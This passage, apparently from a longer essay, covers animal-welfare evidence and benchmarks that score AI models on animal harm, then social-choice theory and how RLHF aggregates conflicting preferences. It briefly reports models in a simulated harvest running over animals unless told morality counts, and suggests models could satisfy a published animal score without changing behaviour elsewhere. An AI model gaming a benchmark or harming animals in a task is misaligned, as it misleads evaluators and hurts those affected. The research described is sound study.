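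The researchers then blocked access to one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of 14 mink. Cortisol rose by 50% without food and by 34% without the pool, but it did not rise without the second nest or the empty compartment. The difference between food and the pool was not statistically significant, but with 14 animals this doesn't show that the two losses were equally stressful. The experiment is good evidence against the defenders' view, because these mink were healthy and came from more than seventy generations of captive animals, yet they worked hard to swim.

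Tests with painkillers come closer to a report of suffering. *Self-selection of analgesic drugs by broiler chickens* (2018) cites a survey in which 90% of intensively reared meat chickens walked abnormally, and notes that people had assumed, with little direct evidence, that this was painful. In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, Danbury (2000) trained lame and healthy birds to tell apart two colours of feed, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones, and the lamest birds ate the most. Taste alone cannot easily explain this, since all the birds had the same feeds.

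The drug also helped lame birds walk. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, healthy birds crossed an obstacle course in about 11 seconds and lame birds in about 34. Carprofen cut the lame birds' time to 18 seconds, removing about 70% of the delay. It also reduces inflammation, which might have made walking easier in ways other than relieving pain, but together the two experiments are strong evidence that the birds were in pain.

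A negative result is harder to interpret. Freire, Glatz and Hinch (2008), in *Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens*, offered the same drug to 80 young hens after beak trimming and found no sign that it relieved pain. The hens may have felt no pain by then, or the drug may not have worked on that kind of pain. An animal's failure to ask for help, like a tenant's failure to complain, can have several causes.

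Animals can also choose things that are bad for them. A mouse will eat poisoned bait because it tastes good, and a researcher relying on a naive choice test would conclude that the mouse prefers the poison. A preference is better evidence when the animal has already felt the consequences, as the lame chickens had.

Unfamiliar options raise a problem similar to Irene's. Vinke (2001), in *Some comments on the review of Nimon and Broom*, asks whether farmed mink can miss what they do not know. The mink in the pool experiment had used the pool for weeks before they lost it, so the experiment shows that mink value swimming once they have tried it but doesn't settle Vinke's question. A farm mink that has never seen a pool may not want one, even though having one could make its life better.

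Researchers also test only the options they think to offer animals, and they have never tested most species. It is also hard to compare species, since a door weighted with one kilogram is much harder for a mink to push open than for a pig.

### Scoring language models on harm to animals

Developers could use such evidence to judge AI systems. Since 2025, several groups have built tests of how models treat animals. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* argues that other feedback is especially unlikely to correct blind spots about animals.

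Some of these tests examine models' written answers. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave 17 models statements that discriminate against animals. Llama 4 Maverick classified 89% of them as discriminatory but only 43% as wrong. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) presents ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and research. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks each answer as pass or fail on up to 13 human-written criteria.

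A high score on such a test can mislead. The model Qwen3-32B scored 0.56 out of 1 on AnimalHarmBench 2.0 when a tester told it to answer as a strict follower of Descartes, who thought that animals were machines. It scored 0.84 when told to oppose all discrimination against animals, and 0.79 with no instructions. These scores rank the three versions sensibly, but 0.79 is far too reassuring for a model that often recommended leather and other animal products without comment.

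Other tests measure what models do. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by asking them to book trips for customers who never mentioned animals. The researchers drew up a list of harmful options from published welfare criteria, and a program checked each purchase against it. Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the worst two avoided them 19% of the time.

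The comparison with chance is unfair to the models, because the researchers made a harmful option the closest match to each request, and a human travel agent might also have booked the bullfight. A more useful result is that, across the 13 scenarios, the models did better where more of the public discussion concerned animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58). They avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. If the models learned this pattern from human writing, they may be least careful about animals that few people publicly defend. The test covers only mammals and birds, not fish or insects.

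*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) applies to models the method that Mason's team applied to mink. Each of nine models drives tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually takes two units of fuel. A program counts the deaths. All the models avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the controls.

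| Model | Animals run over when told that morality counts | Without that instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The instruction did not mention animals, so most of the models evidently counted them as part of morality once someone raised the subject. But the effect was fragile, since four extra lines about how the tractor works raised Gemini's rate of running over animals from about 4% to 39%. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 that animals were part of the score, its rate fell from 19% to 0.6%, which suggests that models could easily satisfy a published animal score without changing how they behave elsewhere. Every model also ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals have owners who could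 complain.

No animal contributes directly to any of these scores. A program can count deaths without a judge, but people decided that a mouse and a cow would each count as one. Several of these benchmarks come from groups that also campaign for animals. A meat producer would probably have chosen different scenarios and labels, though that doesn't make the groups' results wrong.

### Choosing the stand-in

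Northgate could ask an animal charity, a pest controller or its own tenants to speak for the mice, and it would probably get three different answers. Collecting more reports would not help it decide which to believe. If it appoints people to speak for the tenants of 2090, it will receive about one report per appointee, so the count will depend on how many people it appoints rather than on how bad the damp is.

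Northgate also can't leave the choice to the people who already file reports. Today's tenants pay less rent if the waterproofing waits, and they want the mice gone by the weekend. So before it counts anything, Northgate has to decide which animals' suffering matters and what it owes to people who don't exist yet. It should give that decision to someone who doesn't gain from the outcome, and publish the reasons for it. Experiments might later show that it chose badly for the mice, but Nadia won't be able to object until the foundations are already wet.

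## Weighing reports from people who disagree

Even people who can speak for themselves may want incompatible things. The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) imagines a home robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and asks whose preferences it should follow. Northgate has the same problem across 1,000 flats.

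### Three kinds of disagreement

People may disagree about whether something is a harm. Suppose LeaseDesk puts a joke about scroungers in its rent reminders. Three of five tenants call it harmless and two call it degrading. If Northgate records only the majority's answer, its records won't show the disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied this problem in social media posts where people had disagreed about whether a post was hateful or only offensive. Its results suggest that classifiers trained on the majority's labels become overconfident about these posts. But only three people labelled each post, so a two-to-one split might mean that one of them misread it.

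The majority view can also depend on who takes part. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the least consistent annotators were also the most permissive about harm, so removing them makes the remaining group stricter.

People may agree that something is harmful but disagree about how bad it is, sometimes only because they use rating scales differently. The hardest conflicts arise when what relieves one person harms another, because these conflicts remain even if every report is accurate.

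*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for asking people to judge a system: to extend the designers' own judgement, to gather evidence, or to let people decide. It recommends splitting a judgement into parts and choosing a reason for each. Northgate could treat the two complaints about the joke as evidence that it degrades some tenants, then let tenants decide whether two such complaints are enough reason to drop it. The paper acknowledges that somebody must still decide how much each part counts.

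### One broken lift and four rules

Ruth uses a wheelchair and lives on the sixth floor. The lift's motor has failed, and a new one will take two weeks to arrive. Under option A, LeaseDesk switches the lift off, and Ruth cannot leave home. Under option B, it runs the lift on a backup motor, whose noise disturbs twenty neighbours at night. Suppose everyone is honest and uses the same scale from 0 to 100. Ruth rates the harm from option A at 90, and each neighbour rates the harm from option B at 5.

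An aggregation rule turns many people's reports into one judgement or choice. Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | A: lift off | B: noisy motor | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the harm | 90 | 100 | A |
| Count the people harmed | 1 | 20 | A |
| Protect whoever is harmed most | 90 | 5 | B |
| Add up the harm, but ignore any harm less than a quarter as bad as the worst | 90 | 0 | B |

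Suppose Northgate decides it has underestimated Ruth and doubles her number to 180. Nothing in the building has changed, but the sum now favours B by 100 to 180. Raising her number by just over 11% would have been enough. The other three rules give the same answers as before.

Adding up harm therefore requires Northgate to know how many points of a neighbour's harm equal one point of Ruth's. To protect whoever is harmed most, it only needs to know that Ruth's harm is worse than anyone else's. Counting the people harmed needs even less information, but the result depends on what Northgate treats as a harm. If it ignored harms below 6, the count would favour B.

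Northgate doesn't always have to choose a rule. If the noise disturbed only one neighbour, none of the four would favour A. Korinek and Balwit's practical version of social alignment covers cases like this, where people broadly agree. There may also be a third option, such as lending Ruth an empty ground-floor flat. One reply to the forum post similarly argues that AI could improve the world in ways that please almost everyone.

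### Arrow's theorem and how to escape it

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no scientific test could compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Many economists then tried to manage with rankings alone, but rankings have a problem of their own. Suppose Northgate can afford one repair, and three equally large groups of tenants rank the choices like this:

- First group: lift, damp, heating
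- Second group: damp, heating, lift
- Third group: heating, lift, damp

Two-thirds of tenants would rather have Northgate fix the lift than the damp, two-thirds would rather have it fix the damp than the heating, and two-thirds would rather have it fix the heating than the lift. Whichever repair Northgate chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is a general problem. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises the theorem, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking while meeting three conditions:

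1. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
2. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
3. No single person's ranking always becomes society's.

Majority voting meets all three conditions when there are only two options. It also works when the options lie on a line, such as possible temperatures for a shared hallway, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The median person's favourite then beats every other temperature.

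For harm reports, the most important way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more information than rankings. Rules that add up harm or protect whoever is harmed most avoid the result because they compare harm between people. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when we measure how strongly each person feels, if those measurements can't be compared between people.

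Writers on AI sometimes apply the theorem too quickly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges that its conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF, which fits continuous scores to uncertain choices. It concludes more modestly that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, which the lift example already shows.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

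The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between risky options follow the standard axioms of expected utility, so the person acts as if maximising an average of utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
2. Society's preferences follow the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society.

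Harsanyi proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Wojtowicz and colleagues use Harsanyi's theorem to justify training AI systems on weighted sums, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Welfarist Control Design* notes that comparisons between people enter the sum through these weights. Doubling Ruth's number has the same effect on the sum as doubling her weight, so the theorem is compatible with either option for the lift.

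The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose two tenants need the same repair equally badly and Northgate can do only one. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just picking one of them, but a sum with equal weights is the same for both procedures. Sen questioned what the utilities measure. Harsanyi's theorem derives them from choices under risk, and a cautious tenant may just dislike gambling, so it takes a further argument to show that the utilities measure how well someone's life is going.

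### What people would pay or accept

Money seems to offer a common unit. Under the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so.

Suppose Ruth lives on a small pension and could pay at most 60 dollars to keep the lift running. Her 20 neighbours would each pay 10 dollars for quiet, which comes to 200 dollars. If Northgate compares what people are willing to pay, it will switch the lift off. But that result depends on what people can afford. A wealthy tenant who also used a wheelchair might offer 3,000 dollars and keep the lift on.

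Governments sometimes adjust for income. Under a method suggested in British Treasury guidance, a dollar counts about 2.5 times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median. If Ruth earns half the median and her neighbours earn the median, her 60 dollars count as about 148, still less than 200.

Northgate could instead ask people how much money they would want for putting up with the harm. Ruth might want $2,000 to stay indoors for two weeks, and the neighbours might want $25 each, or $500 in total.

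| Starting point | Who wants a change | Most they would pay | Least the others would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lift is off | Ruth | 60 dollars | 500 dollars | It stays off |
| The lift is on | The neighbours | 200 dollars | 2,000 dollars | It stays on |

The compensation test favours whichever arrangement is already in place. In other cases, a change and its reversal can both pass the test, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941.

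People demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, partly because income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. Ownership also contributes to the gap. In a 1990 paper, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported giving coffee mugs to some participants, who typically wanted about twice as much to sell a mug as others would pay for one. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that, on average, people demanded about seven times what they would pay, with smaller gaps for ordinary goods.

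Northgate therefore has to decide who is entitled to what before it asks about money. If Ruth is entitled to leave her home, nobody should ask what she would pay for it. Northgate could run the lift and take 25 dollars off each neighbour's rent. If it actually pays this compensation, the neighbours have much less to complain about.

### Many small complaints against one large one

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about whether the neighbours' complaints can be added together. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, argues that they cannot, because many people's minor headaches do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". Similarly, twenty neighbours each lose a little sleep, but nobody suffers the combined harm of 100.

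This view is hardest to accept when the harms are equal. Suppose carbon monoxide is leaking into one flat in the north building and five flats in the south building, and an engineer can reach only one building in time. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone the same chance. Most people think the engineer should go to the south building.

One of his arguments concerns a choice between saving one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructs it as follows:

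1. If the person who might lose the arm had to choose, he would be permitted to save his arm.
2. What we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do.
3. So it can't be true that we ought to save the other person's life.

Parfit rejects the second premise. The man may favour his arm because it is his own, but a stranger does not have that justification. Northgate is in the stranger's position because the motor does not affect it.

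*Don't Count on Taurek* discusses nonaggregation, the principle that our duties to help people depend on their claims taken one at a time. T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory around a similar idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and different people's complaints can't be added together to justify rejecting a principle. In Scanlon's best-known case, equipment at a television station falls on a worker, Jones, and gives him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. No viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his, so the station should rescue him, and the same reasoning favours Ruth.

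Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, objects to comparing only single complaints. Suppose Northgate can spare either one comfortable tenant a harm of 10 or a thousand of its poorest tenants a harm of 9 each. Comparing complaints one by one seems to favour the comfortable tenant. Scanlon could reply that being badly off makes a complaint stronger, but it still seems wrong that the number of poor tenants makes no difference. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now writes that developing a specific moral theory from this idea "may well have been" a mistake.

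Many people want numbers to count in some cases but not others. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends such a principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, and *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) sets it out step by step. A person's claim is stronger the more that help would improve their life and the worse off they are without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Under this principle, Northgate should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims. The last rule in the lift table is a simple version, with the cut-off at a quarter.

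A quarter is an arbitrary figure. To find a better one, Voorhoeve (2017) suggests in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* that we ask whether we could sympathise with someone who puts their own claim before the strongest competing one. We might sympathise with a neighbour who would lose a job through lack of sleep, but hardly with one who would be slightly tired.

Tomlin's objection is that real groups contain people with claims of different strengths. We then have to decide whether to compare a claim with the strongest claim on the other side or with the strongest claim on either side, and both choices cause trouble. Some invented numbers show why, again with the cut-off at a quarter:

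| Compare each claim with | First group | Second group | Who gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest claim on the other side | One claim of 90 | Four claims of 30 | Second group, 120 to 90 |
| The same, after adding four claims of 10 to both groups | 90 + 40 = 130 | 120; its claims of 10 are irrelevant | First group |
| The strongest claim on either side | Thirteen claims of 10 | Four claims of 30 | First group, 130 to 120 |
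| The same, after adding a claim of 90 to the first group | 90; its claims of 10 are irrelevant | 120 | Second group |

In the first pair of rows, adding the same claims to both groups reverses the decision. In the second pair, the first group loses because someone with a very strong claim joins it. The philosopher Bastian Steuwer has developed another version, Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims, to answer recent objections.

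Tomlin's objection doesn't affect the answer in the lift case, where one person has a strong claim and the other twenty all have the same weak one. But it is a good reason not to let LeaseDesk apply a relevance rule automatically to thousands of mixed complaints. Relevance rules also ignore who caused the harm. If a neighbour had broken the motor by overloading the lift, that neighbour's complaint about the noise would deserve less weight.

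### Complaints about how other people live

Suppose twenty neighbours each report 5 points of distress because a man upstairs lives with another man, and making him move out would cause him 90 points of harm. The numbers are the same as in the lift example, so the neighbours' total of 100 favours making him leave. A rule that protects whoever is harmed most would let him stay, but it would favour making him leave if even one neighbour sincerely reported 95.

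Sen described a deeper form of this problem in 1970, now known as the liberal paradox. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either Prude, Lewd or nobody will read it. Prude would most like nobody to read it but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Now suppose society respects each person's choice about his own reading, and also accepts anything that both of them prefer:

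- Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, because both prefer that.
- Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it, because that is Lewd's own choice.
- Nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it, because that is Prude's own choice.

Each option is worse than some other option, so even a small amount of personal freedom can conflict with giving people what they all want. The conflict disappears if society ignores Prude's and Lewd's preferences about each other's reading.

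Some philosophers would exclude such preferences more generally. Harsanyi thought the sum should leave out preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Ronald Dworkin worried about all "external" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get, including kind ones. A strict rule against external preferences would exclude a neighbour's wish for Irene's grandson to have a dry room, but the neighbour's report would still be evidence that the boy is being harmed.

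Northgate could ask whether the harm would remain if the person reporting it had no opinion about how the neighbour should live. Noise would still wake them, but the two men's relationship would no longer upset them. This test works in most cases but fails if someone hangs a swastika flag opposite a Jewish family's window. The family's distress depends on what the flag means, but the flag is also a threat against them. Northgate should also consider whether the conduct targets the person who complains.

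Malicious preferences can matter even more if people bargain over an AI system's goals. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In one version, delegates negotiate on everyone's behalf, and if they fail to agree, a lottery gives one of them control.

Suppose ten households negotiate over LeaseDesk in this way. Nine want ordinary things, but Steve wants to cut off everyone else's heating, which would leave each of them 50 points worse off. Steve has a 10% chance of winning the lottery, so each of the nine would give up as much as 5 points to prevent this, and Steve could gain up to 45 points by agreeing to leave them alone. He could gain up to 90 if he wanted to do something twice as harmful, while a household that wished its neighbours well would have no such threat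 to trade.

One reply is that there may be a limit to how bad any outcome can be for someone, which would limit the reward for cruelty but not remove it. A better remedy is to count a wish about another person only if it shows concern for that person's well-being or that person agrees to it. It could also help to change the fallback so that a failed negotiation leaves things as they were, because Steve would then have no threat to bargain with.

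### What RLHF does when people disagree

Standard RLHF already uses a rule for combining people's preferences, although developers rarely choose it for that purpose. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to another randomly chosen one.

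For the lift, 20 of 21 people, or about 95%, would prefer option A. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score about 3 points higher than B, because 1 / (1 + e⁻³) is about 95%. Doubling Ruth's harm wouldn't change the scores, since she still makes only one choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF has the same expected effect as picking a random rater for each decision and following that person's choice, provided that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features and the training questions match those the system will face. Under that procedure, Ruth would get her way in about one of every 21 decisions.

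The Borda rule also breaks Arrow's second condition. Suppose three of five raters prefer draft X of a letter to draft Y. LeaseDesk then produces Z, a clumsy paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below Y.

| Draft | Share of comparisons won without Z | Share won with Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | 70% |
| Z | – | 20% |

Y now comes first, though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. This matters because language models produce many near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Some developers instead record only the majority's choice for each pair before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. X would win under this rule, but so would option A for the lift.

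A reward model can even give the lower score to an answer that everyone prefers. This can happen when it scores answers by a few shared features, such as politeness and length. The same feature weights have to fit all the comparisons, so they may contradict a unanimous judgement if other comparisons affect the fit more. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explores ways to make this kind of training meet basic conditions, such as scoring an answer higher when everyone prefers it.

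### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly these methods can serve people on average. They say that RLHF fits its reward to a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices. A method's distortion is the worst possible value of

average utility of the best policy / average utility of the policy the method chooses

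A value of 1 is perfect. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β describes how reliably people choose what is better for them. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | How often people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
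| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

More reliable choices make it harder to tell how strong people's preferences are. People who hardly care often choose inconsistently, so we can estimate the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses. If everyone always chose the option they preferred, a mild preference would lead to the same choices as a desperate one.

For example, suppose 20% of tenants depend on a lift, which is worth 1 to them, and the other 80% would get 0.1 from quiet. With β at 5, the first group chooses the lift 99% of the time, and the second chooses it 38% of the time. The votes split almost evenly:

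0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50

Yet the lift gives tenants an average benefit of 0.20, compared with only 0.08 for quiet. In Gölz and colleagues' proof, one valuable option looks identical in the votes to many others, so any method will probably miss it.

Nash learning from human feedback matches this lower limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. RLHF has a weaker guarantee, with a distortion of at most about 6.4 when β is 5. When developers limit how much training may change the model, as they usually do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The reward model mostly fits the comparisons that people made most often, and these may be a poor guide to the few answers the model being trained can still move towards.

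These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare real systems lose. They also take average utility as the goal. Even a method with a distortion of 1 would switch off Ruth's lift, because total harm is 90 under option A and 100 under option B.

More information from each person can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, while one comparison can't distinguish a group that doesn't care from one that is bitterly divided. How long people take to answer may also show how much they care. In harm reports, people can directly describe how much is at stake, for example that Ruth can't go out for two weeks, but they also have a reason to exaggerate.

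### Different answers for different people

Some disagreements disappear if the system treats people differently. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* gives the example of 60% of raters who like direct answers and 40% who like careful qualifications. A chatbot can give each group the kind of answer it prefers.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash learning guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. Its algorithm keeps a recommended mixture of answers for each group and combines the mixtures for someone who belongs to several groups. The algorithm needs only one comparison per person.

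They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six groups based on characteristics such as age, expertise and having children. They measured the distortion for whichever group did worst:

| Method | Worst group's distortion, averaged over many runs |
|---|---|
| Group-specific learning | 1.08 |
| One of the four coffees at random | 1.12 |
| The same algorithm without separate groups | 1.25 |
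| Nash learning for everyone together | 1.28 |

A single policy learned for everybody served the worst-off group less well than handing out coffee at random. The researchers simulated the comparisons from people's ratings and chose the groups partly by judgement, after seeing some of the data. The result is still useful evidence that a policy can suit a population overall but fail a group within it.

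Disagreement about coffee is easy to handle because each person drinks their own. Ruth and her neighbours share a lift, so Northgate can't run it for her and switch it off for them.

For shared outcomes, a developer could train a separate reward model for each group and protect the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Tomas manipulated with a false report, can do this, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) mentions it as an alternative to a single reward. But a group's average can hide harm to individuals. If Northgate had twenty tenants in wheelchairs and only Ruth lived upstairs, their average harm under option A would be 4.5, less than the neighbours' 5, so the method would switch off the lift.

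Wojtowicz and colleagues instead protect individuals by maximising total welfare while letting nobody fall below a chosen floor. In effect, this gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. For Ruth, any weight above about 1.11 would keep the lift running.

In a test using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, standard RLHF and maximising total welfare each left some people worse off than choosing at random would have. Setting a floor on each person's welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it further. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

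These floors apply to a person's average welfare across all of the system's decisions. LeaseDesk could therefore leave Ruth unable to go out for two weeks and still meet her floor by treating her well for most of the year. To prevent that, Northgate would need a separate limit on how much any single decision may harm her. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floors. If Northgate alone sets them, it will decide how much harm its own tenants have to put up with.
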